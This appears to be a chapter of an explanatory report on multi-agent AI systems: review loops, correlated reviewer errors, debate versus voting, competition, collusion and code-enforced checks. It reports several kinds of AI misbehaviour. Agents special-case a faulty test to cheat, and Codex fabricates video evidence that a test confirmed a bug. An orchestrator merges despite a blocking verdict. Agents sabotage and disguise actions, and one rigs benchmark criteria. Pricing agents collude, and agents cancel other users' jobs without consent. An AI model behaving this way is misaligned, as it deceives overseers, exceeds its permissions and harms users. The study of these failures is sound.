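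A reviewer can see only the draft, or also the user's request, the writer's reasoning and the output of test runs. The writer's reasoning may explain an odd choice, but may also lead the reviewer to accept a mistaken assumption. Without the request, a reviewer could notice that a date-handling function crashes on February 29, but not that the user wanted it to put the day before the month.

The request is also the natural standard for a reviewer to check against. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a reviewer with no external specification is "still checking code against code, not code against intent", even if it runs on another company's model. Criteria in the reviewer's prompt can partly make up for a missing specification. But the experiment with strict and lenient safety judges showed that rewording the criteria can move a reviewer's threshold without improving its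 judgment.

A reviewer's verdict may block the work or be advisory. *Meta-Agent* (2026) designs agent teams from a task description. If a design fails a check, the program regenerates it before the team starts work. When the verdict is only advisory, the orchestrator reads the objections and decides whether to act on them.

A loop that ends at the first approval gives a bad draft several chances to pass. Suppose the reviewer catches a certain fault 70% of the time, and the writer keeps resubmitting the draft without fixing it. If the judgments are independent, the chance that the reviewer rejects the draft three times running is $0.7^3$, or about 34%, so the fault gets through the other 66% of the time. Giving the reviewer its earlier objections and asking whether the writer has dealt with them should reduce this risk. A reviewer may also find something to criticize in every draft, which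 is why many loops have a maximum number of rounds.

### Two reviewers with the same blind spot

A second reviewer is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each of two reviewers misses a fraction $m$ of the faults, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their misses. At $\rho = 0$ the misses are independent, and at $\rho = 1$ both reviewers miss exactly the same faults. The fraction that both miss is

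$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m).$$

If two reviewers each miss 30% of errors, and their misses are independent, both will miss $0.3^2$, or 9%, of errors. With a correlation of 0.6 between their misses, both will miss $0.09 + 0.6 \times 0.21$, or 21.6%.

| Correlation between misses | Faults that both miss | Share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 70% |
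| 0.39 | 17.2% | 43% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 28% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 0% |

Copies of one model tend to behave alike because they share weights and often much of their prompt. Random sampling gives them some variety, so one copy may catch another's careless slip, but a gap in knowledge or a habit from training is likely to affect them all. In Anthropic's report on agent swarms, 18 of 30 agents that started building a game at the same time gave their branch of the code the same name, and in several runs of a writing workshop, agents with no assigned subject titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

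Models from different companies also share errors. The 0.39 in the table comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, who had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With $k$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is roughly

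$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that models often agree when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often.

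Repeated checks can help less when they share a prompt. *A Model-Conditional Audit of Decision-Valid Quotienting for Repeated LLM Verifiers* (2026) simulated repeated checks with the same error rate but different kinds of dependence between their errors. Taking the majority verdict of five checks improved balanced accuracy by 11.0 percentage points when the errors were independent, but by only 5.1 points when many of them came from a common prompt.

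### What a fresh context can fix

Putting the reviewer in its own context helps with one problem, a model's leniency toward work it has just produced. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had models write fixes for real software problems and rate their correctness from 0 to 10. When fixes appeared in a new conversation, as material from the user, models rated a working fix above a failing one about 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its fix in a later turn of the same conversation, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the fix in one reply. Models were most lenient toward fixes that failed.

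Telling a model explicitly that it had written the code had little effect on the bias, which came mainly from the code's position in the conversation. Starting a new session should therefore help more than adding "judge this as if someone else wrote it" to a running one. Letting the models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

A fresh context does much less to change which errors a reviewer notices. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, planted five errors in each, and compared several kinds of reviewer. Reviews in the original session scored 27.1% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and reviews in a new session scored 28.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. Agarwal cited an earlier analysis by Song that favored fresh contexts more clearly, but Song has since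 excluded one set of records of doubtful origin. A second pass in the original session scored 21.7%, significantly worse than a single review in a new one.

Two Claude reviews in separate new sessions shared 52% of their findings, and a Claude review in the original session overlapped with one in a new session by 60%. The overlap between Claude and models from other developers was 37–46%. Changing the model therefore seems to vary the findings more than changing the context does.

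One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, while two by Claude found 64. The counts for the mixed pair imply a correlation of about 0.31 between the two models' misses. Much of the gain may come from adding a better reviewer, since a single GPT-5.4 review also found 64 errors and two did nearly as well as the mixed pair. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model from a different developer, had an F1 score of only 24.0% when given the request as well as the work.

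Song's experiment used Korean texts. A program matched findings to the planted errors and probably miscounted some. It also counted correct reports of other faults as false alarms. Even so, the experiment gives developers little reason to assume that a second opinion from just any other model will help.

### Reviews that skip the hard part

A reviewer may be able to find a fault and still not run the check that would reveal it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures from seven agent frameworks into a taxonomy. Incorrect verification accounted for 9.1% of the failures, missing or incomplete verification for 8.2%, and stopping too early for 6.2%. Verifier agents often made only superficial checks despite being prompted to check thoroughly. Adding a check of whether the program met the user's overall goal raised ChatDev's success rate by 15.6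 percentage points. The models were from the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, so the percentages are out of date.

*An adversarial QE sub-agent that polices code standards* (2026), by a developer at the software-testing company mabl, describes the same weakness with a stronger separation of roles. The quality agent had no tools for editing code. It could only write a plan for verifying a change and a report with evidence. The developer wanted conflict between an agent that was eager to ship and one that demanded proof.

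The quality agent was good at spotting missing regression tests, gaps in test coverage and leftover ticket numbers. It also correctly identified changes that needed a test on a live preview of the product, but the orchestrator avoided running those tests. Sometimes the orchestrator asked the user to choose from a list that included "complete with offline checks only", which made skipping the live test look like the obvious choice. Once it proceeded without asking, despite a verdict of "BLOCKED", reasoning that the unit tests had passed and live validation could wait until after the merge.

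This is one developer's report, with no counts, but it shows clearly where the process failed. The reviewer had the right standard and reached the right verdict, but could not stop the release. Requiring a reviewer's approval is not sufficient either, since it did not reliably make the teams in *Aligning AI Teams* safer.

### Debate against voting

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually for a few rounds. A majority vote then decides the final answer. If the group beats a single agent, the improvement could come from the debate or from having several answers to vote on.

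In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of debate from the effect of voting by also counting the votes before any discussion. The table shows average accuracy on seven sets of questions for groups of five copies of a small model.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
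| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting alone did better than debate for both models, and longer debates did worse than shorter ones. But Qwen's result depends heavily on one arithmetic test, where voting scored 99% and the two-round debate scored 76%. Without that test, Qwen averages 73.2% with voting and 73.4% with the two-round debate, while Llama still does about 2.5 points better with voting.

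Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer. Each round, the agent adds one to the count for every answer it sees. Suppose it starts with six counts for the right answer and four for the wrong one, a belief of 60%, and sees five answers from agents with the same belief. On average three of the five are right, so its belief becomes $(6+3)/(10+5)$, which is still 60%. In this model the belief is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. A single debate can move the agents toward the right answer or away from it, but on average debate doesn't bring them closer.

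The model's agents count answers without weighing the arguments, which leaves out the main reason for holding a debate. Models with other assumptions give different results. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this theory alongside one by Hu and others, which proves that debate can beat voting under certain conditions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) shows that belief in the right answer should rise on average if agents give more weight to confident answers and those answers are more likely to be right. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), some debates departed from the neutral pattern, and the gains were larger where the first answers left more room for a correct proposal to win.

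### Debate at equal cost

Five agents that debate for three rounds make 15 model calls, and each call after the first round includes the other agents' messages. In a test reported in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), such a debate used about as many tokens as 22 separate answers. A fair comparison of debate with another method therefore gives both the same number of tokens.

In that test, which used Llama 3.1 8B on 250 difficult exam questions, debate scored 56.7%. Voting over separate answers scored an estimated 58.1% with the same amount of computation, a difference that chance could easily explain. Replacing the other agents' messages with messages about different questions lowered the debate's score only to 55.0%, so the content of the arguments contributed little. Debate also made unanimous agreement a less reliable sign that an answer was correct. All five agents gave the same wrong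 answer on 16.4% of questions after debating, compared with 2.4% when they answered separately.

*PACE* also reanalyzes 474 published comparisons of systems of communicating agents with repeated sampling or a single agent on a matched budget. The communicating systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did not score higher in 74% of the comparisons. Where studies matched a budget, the average gap was 1.2 points. Six of the nine studies were skeptical audits, so these averages do not represent the whole literature.

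*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single agents with teams on multi-step questions, giving both the same budget of thinking tokens. Single agents matched or beat the teams in all three model families tested. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent has trouble using everything in its context, which fits Anthropic's advice to divide work by context. The single agents' advantage was smaller than the title suggests. Across the 96 configurations that *PACE* extracted, teams trailed by an average of 0.7 points and were ahead in 32.

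Sajjadi Mohammadabadi offers a simple account of when another round helps. Let $a$ be the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer during a round, and $b$ the chance that a right agent abandons it. If the agents' average accuracy is $p$, the round changes it by

$$(1-p)\,a - p\,b,$$

which is positive only when $p < a/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.1$, the threshold is 75%. A round would raise the accuracy of agents that start at 60% by 6 points, but lower that of agents that start at 85% by 4 points. Debate is therefore more promising on questions the agents often get wrong, provided that they are better at recognizing a right answer than at producing one. The formula describes the average agent, not the group's vote, and treats the two chances as fixed.

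### Dissent on instruction

Debates also fail because agents give in too easily. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes a "disagreement collapse" in which agents abandon correct answers to agree with the others. They may still retain the better answer. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), small models that yielded to a scripted majority still internally represented the intermediate fact behind their original answer, though this does not show that they still believed that answer.

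A common remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate. One prompt in *RedDebate* (2025) tells an agent to "always disagree" with the others' responses, "regardless of their correctness". An agent that follows this instruction objects to sound and faulty work alike, so an objection alone is not evidence of a fault. Only the content of the objection can help, and only if the other agents act on it.

In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 political and social questions, with instructions to be friendly, neutral or hostile. Depending on the group, agents reported strong agreement in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions, and in only 10–19% under hostile ones. A separate model that read the replies without knowing the instructions largely confirmed the difference in tone. But the agents' first and last choices were the same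 in 92–97% of cases.

Most of this disagreement was staged, in that it changed the conversation but not the agents' positions. The questions were matters of opinion, so keeping a position was not a mistake. But someone who read only the transcript would have thought the hostile instructions had produced a much deeper debate.

Some models don't act out an adversarial role they are assigned. In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), six agents, one with an adversarial persona, voted on the provisions of a constitution. The adversarial agent voted against provisions 94% of the time when it ran on a model from Z.ai and never when it ran on one from Mistral. People can also struggle to play devil's advocate. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites research in which people argued less persuasively for positions they did not hold.

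Asking agents to state the disagreement they already have looks more promising. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model a discussion in which agents may hide their disagreement with the majority. A wrong majority can be overturned only if the rate of withholding is below

$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a},$$

where $\gamma$ is the net rate at which agents who see dissent move to the correct answer, and $a$ is the rate at which agents come to accept an answer because they have stated it. If $\gamma$ were 0.3 and $a$ 0.2, discussion could correct a wrong majority only if agents withheld less than 60% of their dissent. Telling agents not to withhold it increased the gain from discussion. Unlike an order to disagree with everything, this instruction leaves agreement available as an honest answer, so an objection still means something.

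### A fact that only one agent knows

Discussion should be most useful when the agents have different information. Researchers test this with a "hidden profile" task, in which the facts known to every agent favor the wrong option and the decisive facts are spread among individual agents.

Anthropic gave such tasks to groups of four agents, which had to choose between two job candidates, investments or properties. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, but groups running on the other models did so in 17–36%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the shared facts misled most of these groups, and discussion did not correct the mistake. Anthropic compares this with human groups, whose members may not mention what only they know, or may drop it once the others seem to agree.

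In a *PACE* experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, debate also failed to combine evidence divided among five agents. After debating, the agents picked the right one of four options in 18.2% of cases, while a single call with all the evidence did so in 92.5%. All five agents shared all their private facts in only 6% of cases. The agents failed to share information, as in the payroll example in *TeamGym*, though none had anything to gain by hiding it.

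Teaching agents to defer to a lone dissenter would create a different weakness. In another Anthropic experiment, an agent chose routes using reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied. Most models chose worse routes the more often that scout lied, although they could have caught it by comparing its reports with the others'. A reviewer needs to take an unusual claim seriously and also check it.

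### Peer review in a search for vulnerabilities

Anthropic also tried peer review on work that splits up easily. It gave 45 agents identical prompts to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents could talk on a shared forum, as in the game-building experiment. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic ran independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code.

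With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 vulnerabilities and the independent agents found 21. But the swarm used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents, and about half of its findings were outside the core directories that the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, the two methods found about the same number of vulnerabilities per token. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods.

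The swarm's agents could look wherever they expected to find flaws, and they built tools and specialized in particular types of flaw. Any of these could explain the swarm's results. Anthropic did not run a swarm without peer review or without the arbiter, so the experiment can't show how much either contributed. Assigned roles can't explain the specialization, because the agents all had identical prompts.

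### When a rejected cheat still spreads

A reviewer can correctly judge work to be bad and still leave it where other agents will see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested the consequences in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which a correct program would fail. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents could honestly report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it, or they could cheat by writing code that recognized the test's input and returned the answer the test required.

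Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted then cheated, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

Vaid then had an AI reviewer judge the submissions. It approved only one of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats in the record, about 34%, went on to cheat. In another experiment, only 4 of 68 agents with an empty record cheated, but the two groups were not matched.

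The cheat's status still affected how often agents copied it. When Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only its status, 96% copied it if the record listed it as accepted. The share fell to 68% when the record added that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the teammate. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission to cheat. Rejection removes that permission, but the code still shows them how to pass the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. None of the experiments tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread, but Vaid suggests trying it.

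A written standard can also encourage cheating. When Vaid told single agents that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without an example of cheating to copy. The statement was accurate, but it made passing the tests more prominent than the instruction not to cheat. A definition of done that mentions only passing tests carries the same risk.

The other OpenAI models also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This result may not hold in other settings. Vaid cites a different study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

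Cheating spread less to new work when agents had separate contexts. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

Warnings from honest teammates also reduced cheating, but the effect depended on where and when they appeared. When the record listed a cheat as accepted, a note beside an honest agent's code had almost no effect. When the cheat had no label, a chat message that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18. In groups with one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings were much less effective when the record listed the cheat as accepted; 82% of warned agents still cheated, compared with 20% when the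 cheat was unlabeled.

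## Rivalry and opposed goals

The agents in Vaid's teams copied one another's cheats. A developer might hope that rivals would expose cheating instead, and so set agents against each other, as in the bug hunt, where the skeptic gains by disproving the finder. Rivalry might also increase effort, since people often work harder when only the best result wins a prize.

### What a tournament needs

Economists call such a contest a tournament, and Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen worked out the theory in 1981. An employer who can't measure effort can still see which of two salespeople sold more, and a bad year for the whole market hurts both equally. Let $W_1$ and $W_2$ be the winner's and the loser's pay, $P$ the chance of winning, and $c(e)$ the cost of effort $e$. Each salesperson does best by adding effort until

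$$(W_1 - W_2)\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial e} = c'(e).$$

If the winner gets $200 more than the loser, and another hour of work raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, that hour is worth $20. The prize won't increase the effort of someone who doesn't want the money or can't work any harder. The scheme also fails if contestants collude, because two salespeople who agree to take the afternoon off still have an even chance of winning.

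A prompt that announces a contest between agents usually meets only the condition about effort. The prize exists only in the prompt's wording, and contestants that run on the same model may make the same choices without agreeing to.

### Elimination wording in debates

In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) added a contest to a debate between Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. In the prompt, they told the agents that the discussion was a zero-sum game, that the only winner would be the agent whose proposal an evaluator adopted, and that the loser would "be removed from the platform". They also told the agents that their first priority was the task. In some of the debates, a judge commented on the quality of the proposals after each round.

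The table gives accuracy for the search questions and the factuality of the agents' claims for the other two tasks, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A language model scored competitive conduct, which covers boasting, inflammatory language, attacks on opponents and flattery.

| Task | Version | Accuracy or factuality | Drift from the topic | Competitive conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search questions | Ordinary debate | 0.24 | 14.7% | 0.07 |
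| | Contest | 0.20 | 30.0% | 0.19 |
| | Contest with judge | 0.10 | 0% | 0.08 |
| Research proposals | Ordinary debate | 0.28 | 25.4% | 0.25 |
| | Contest | 0.10 | 17.5% | 1.15 |
| | Contest with judge | 0.21 | 5.4% | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Ordinary debate | 0.50 | 14.7% | 0.27 |
| | Contest | 0.26 | 80.7% | 1.18 |
| | Contest with judge | 0.36 | 9.1% | 0.71 |

The contest made the agents more combative on every task and did not improve their answers on any. The loss of accuracy on search questions was small and could be due to chance, but factuality roughly halved on the essays and fell by more than half on the proposals. The judge made the debates calmer but halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge discouraged the speculative guesses that hard searches require.

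The prompt combined a threat with a new goal, winning the evaluator's approval, and no version contained only one of them. The goal alone might explain the boasting, because an agent that needs its proposal adopted has a reason to advertise it.

After each debate, the researchers told every agent once that it had won and once that it had lost, and asked each time why it had competed so hard. The model o3 blamed the rules in 7% of cases when it believed it had won and in 86% when it believed it had lost. For Claude Opus 4, the figures were 42% and 2%. The debate record was the same in both conditions, so these explanations are weak evidence of why the agents behaved as they did.

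### Elimination rules in a market

*MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses a market simulation to separate the parts of such a prompt. Agents read about a viral event, then chose a meme and an online community to post it in. Popular posts earned karma, a score based on votes. Some memes were harmful, such as those containing slurs or invented claims about a public figure, and the prompt warned that moderators might remove them.

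All ten models tested chose harmful memes more often under a prompt that combined several kinds of pressure, by 14.8 percentage points on average. The researchers then changed one element at a time for three of the models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-32B), using the same 33 events.

| Element added | Change in harmful choices (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Order to pursue karma aggressively | −2.0 | −12.2 to +8.2 |
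| Threatening language | −3.0 | −10.1 to +3.0 |
| Target raised from 25,000 to 50,000 karma | −1.0 | −10.2 to +8.2 |
| Calmly worded rule that agents below the target are eliminated | +9.2 | +1.0 to +17.3 |
| Aggressive wording on top of that rule | +2.0 | −7.1 to +11.1 |

Only the elimination rule had a detectable effect, and its size is uncertain. In an earlier test with the same models, adding the rule raised harmful choices by about 20 points. The instruction to pursue karma may have had no detectable effect because earning karma was already the agents' job. That would fit Zaman and colleagues' distinction between new rules and restated goals.

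The rule led the agents to make more harmful choices, but these didn't help them survive. At the simulation's removal rate of 30%, the best harmful meme had about half the expected karma of the best harmless joke, and it was the worse choice in all 98 events tested.

Another test provides evidence against self-preservation as the explanation. When the models advised a client under the same pressure instead of investing for themselves, they recommended harmful memes 9.1 points more often than they had chosen them, mostly because of Gemini 3 Flash.

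### Aggressive bargaining

An agent's hostile manner can also have almost no effect on the outcome. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, some of whom asked their agents to be friendly and others to bargain hard.

Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that came from the higher asking prices they had set beforehand. The choice of model mattered more. Opus 4.5 got $2.68 more than the smaller Haiku 4.5 when selling the same item and paid $2.45 less when buying it, in a market with a median price of $12. The employees chose their own instructions, so the evidence on bargaining style is weaker than a randomized test would give.

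### Sellers that stop competing

An assigned goal can have a much larger effect than a threat or a tone of voice. In the Bertrand pricing game, sellers of the same product set their prices at the same time and customers buy from the cheapest. Each seller gains by slightly undercutting the others, which should push prices down towards cost.

Anthropic put three to eight agents in such a game, gave them identical wholesale costs and told each to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, because fierce competition also leads to equal prices. The relevant measure is how far prices stay above the competitive level, which Anthropic doesn't report.

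Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, measured collusion among sellers running on DeepSeek-R1. They instructed the agent to maximize profit over a long period in some prompts and over a short period in others.

| Sellers | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two with a short horizon | about 0% |
| One short, one long | 10% |
| Two with a long horizon | 22% |
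| Three with a long horizon | 36% |
| Four with a long horizon | 11% |
| Five with a long horizon | 3% |

A seller that cares about later rounds has a reason to avoid a price war, and the agents often mentioned this in their written reasoning. High prices were harder to sustain in larger groups. Anthropic's agents colluded in groups of up to eight, but the models and the game were different, so the results need not conflict.

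Small changes in wording also matter. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with two prompts, neither of which mentioned collusion. One stressed long-run profit, and the other pointed out that lower prices could sell more. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher ones, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. The second prompt probably changed the agents' priorities, since agents with the first prompt already understood that lower prices sell more.

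### Three agents and one backend

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same model conflicting jobs. All three had to move the same backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, from Python, but each had a different target language. None knew at first that the others existed. The runs lasted four hours, with 120 runs per model.

With every model tested, the agents soon treated one another's changes as deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another's work, protected their own and disguised some of their actions. Anthropic sorted the outcomes into force (one agent shut the others out), passivity (all but one gave up), truce (all agreed on a way to stop) and no settlement.

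- Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6: most runs ended by force or never settled, with dozens still unresolved after four hours.
- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview: most runs settled within two hours. Some Mythos Preview runs ended by force at first, before the agents reversed it and made a truce.
- Mythos 5: 98% of runs ended in a truce, most of them within two hours. Some of these truces also came after one agent had locked the others out.

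In the successful truces, agents often worked out that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. They then cleaned up, apologized in writing and asked for a human to decide.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents set up their own tournament, a speed test of the three versions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, proposed criteria that looked neutral but would probably favor Rust. Its private reasoning included a reminder not to be seen "metric shopping". The other two agents lost and gave up the work their users had assigned. This ended the conflict, but under rules that a rival had helped to write.

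Anthropic describes no prize or threat in this experiment. The agents came into conflict because their ordinary tasks were incompatible. A goal determines when an agent's work is finished, so the agent has to deal with anything that prevents it from finishing. A promise of points doesn't direct the agent in this way unless its task is to earn points. But a goal can also strongly affect behavior in ways the developer didn't want. Sellers told to maximize profit colluded, where an economist might expect them to compete, and programmers told to finish a migration committed sabotage.

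### Restoring cooperation between selfish agents

Points do matter when the prompt makes them the goal. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told six models to maximize their own points in four games where selfish play leaves everyone worse off. In their prisoner's dilemma, players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

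In a single round, the recent models defected 100% of the time in most cases, whether or not they reasoned first. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then added mechanisms that could make cooperation worthwhile. A score of 0 is the result when everyone defects, and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | How it works | Average score | Score after selection |
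|---|---|---|---|
| None | One round, no agreements | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short record | New partners see a player's recent actions | 0.32 | not available |
| Reputation, long record | They also see how earlier partners had behaved | 0.23 | not available |
| Mediation | Players can let a third party choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
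| Contract | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column shows results from a simulated population in which higher-scoring models become more common. This selection drives out the cooperative GPT-4o when there is no mechanism, but favors cooperation when there is repetition, mediation or contracts.

Repetition supports cooperation because a player can punish defection later. The chance of another round was 0.8. If both players cooperate until one defects, then defect in every later round, steady cooperation earns an average of $2/(1-0.8) = 10$ points, while defecting at once earns an average of $3 + 0.8 \times 1/(1-0.8) = 7$. The same threat of punishment can keep sellers' prices high, and Tewolde and colleagues warn that mechanisms for cooperation could also support collusion.

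All of these mechanisms can in theory sustain full cooperation, so the differences in their results reflect how well the models used them. Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that the incentives in a contract are explicit, whereas a player has to interpret a reputation. Each mechanism had only one or two versions, and a better reputation system might do well.

Tewolde and colleagues doubt that telling agents to be considerate is enough, because every user or model provider would have to choose to do it. An agent that sacrifices its own payoff may also lose out to selfish ones, as GPT-4o did. They did not test considerate prompts in these games. Their objection is weaker when a pipeline has one owner, who can give every agent the group-minded instruction that worked in the contract experiment by Huang and colleagues.

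### One agent per user

Agents that serve different people can do badly together even when nobody tells them to compete. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared two arrangements, one in which each user had a separate agent and one in which a single coordinator served everyone. The users shared a token budget, a queue for merging code before a release, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. The table gives results for teams whose agents could send messages, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

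| Shared resource | Opus 5, team | Opus 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token budget | 30% | 64% | 12% | 32% |
| Merge queue | 81% | 92% | 78% | 93% |
| Clinic calendar | 70.5% | 84.3% | 65.3% | 74.2% |

For group orders and bookings, the coordinator honored one user's specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, about twice as often as the teams did.

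Some of this was open conflict. On the token budget, the GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so interfering could raise the total score even though the affected users would resent it.

But much of the loss had little to do with rivalry. In teams of four, 66% of Sonnet 5 agents did anything with the budget, and in teams of sixteen only 10% did. At the clinic, Sonnet 5 agents often offered urgent patients a waiting list or self-care advice instead of an appointment. A coordinator also sees every request at once, so the setups being compared differ in the information available as well as in the agents' loyalties.

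Most of the successful remedies gave agents a priority or a procedure. On the token budget, adding a lead agent told to maximize the total value of the work helped at every team size. At the clinic, the best set of instructions told agents to book urgent patients for the same day, act on facts from another caller, and make the booking before ending the call. These instructions raised the teams' success rates to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the coordinators' scores.

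Letting only a lead agent check out made little difference to group orders. Paliskara and colleagues reran orders and bookings that had failed. Opus 5 teams honored the request in 45.5% of reruns with no changes and in 47.4% when only a lead could check out. Teams usually failed because an agent completed the order before another agent's message had entered its context. When code blocked checkout until the agent had read its waiting messages, teams honored the request in 73.1% of reruns.

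## Checks enforced by code, permissions and selection

Code that blocks a checkout until an agent has read its messages works whether or not the agent would follow a written rule to read them. Developers can enforce most prompted roles, incentives and checks in the same way, by changing what an agent can do or what happens to its work afterwards.

| Device | Version in the prompt | Version in code | What the code leaves open |
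|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewer | "Do not edit the code." | The reviewer has no tool that can write files, and the program merges only what it approves | Whether the reviewer looked carefully |
| Definition of done | "Finish only when all tests pass." | The program runs the tests and keeps the task open if any fail | Whether the tests cover what the user wants |
| Bug report | "Report only real bugs." | A report counts only if its test fails on a clean copy of the project | Whether the test expects the right behavior |
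| Points | "You earn ten points for each bug." | The program counts confirmed bugs and gives the next task to the agent with the best record | Whether the count measures useful work |

A small gap can undo any of these checks. A reviewer with no editing tool can still overwrite a file if it has access to a command line. Its rejection has no effect if the orchestrator can merge the change anyway, as happened at mabl.

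Recorded scores are useful only if the agents differ. When two agents run on the same model with the same prompt and no memory, any difference between their records is luck, and giving the next task to the one with the better record achieves nothing. When they differ in model, prompt or saved notes, assigning tasks by score shifts work towards the better agent, although short records are unreliable. If one agent succeeds at 80% of tasks and another at 70%, then after ten tasks each, the worse agent will have the better record about 22% of the time.

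### One rule in three forms

Suppose the developer of the date converter wants the writer to run the tests before finishing.

When a prompt tells the writer agent to run the tests, the agent may skip them, run only a few, or run them all and misread the result. Unless somebody searches the log of its commands, there is little evidence of what it did beyond its own report.

The developer could instead require a report that lists the command, the number of tests and the output. This gives a reader details to check, and an agent that skipped the tests would have to invent them. But the agent still produces the evidence. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* (2026), the programmer Dan Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex which change to a project had introduced a bug in its interface. After several impossible answers, Codex named a plausible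 change and said a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video. The video convincingly showed the feature working before the change and failing after it, but Codex had filmed an artificial browser environment built to produce that result. Luu discovered this only by trying to reproduce the bug by hand.

That happened with a 2025 model, and Luu still finds such evidence useful. Requiring a video or a reproduction seemed to reduce false bug reports somewhat, and repeated checks of that evidence by independent agents reduced them further, though Luu gives no figures.

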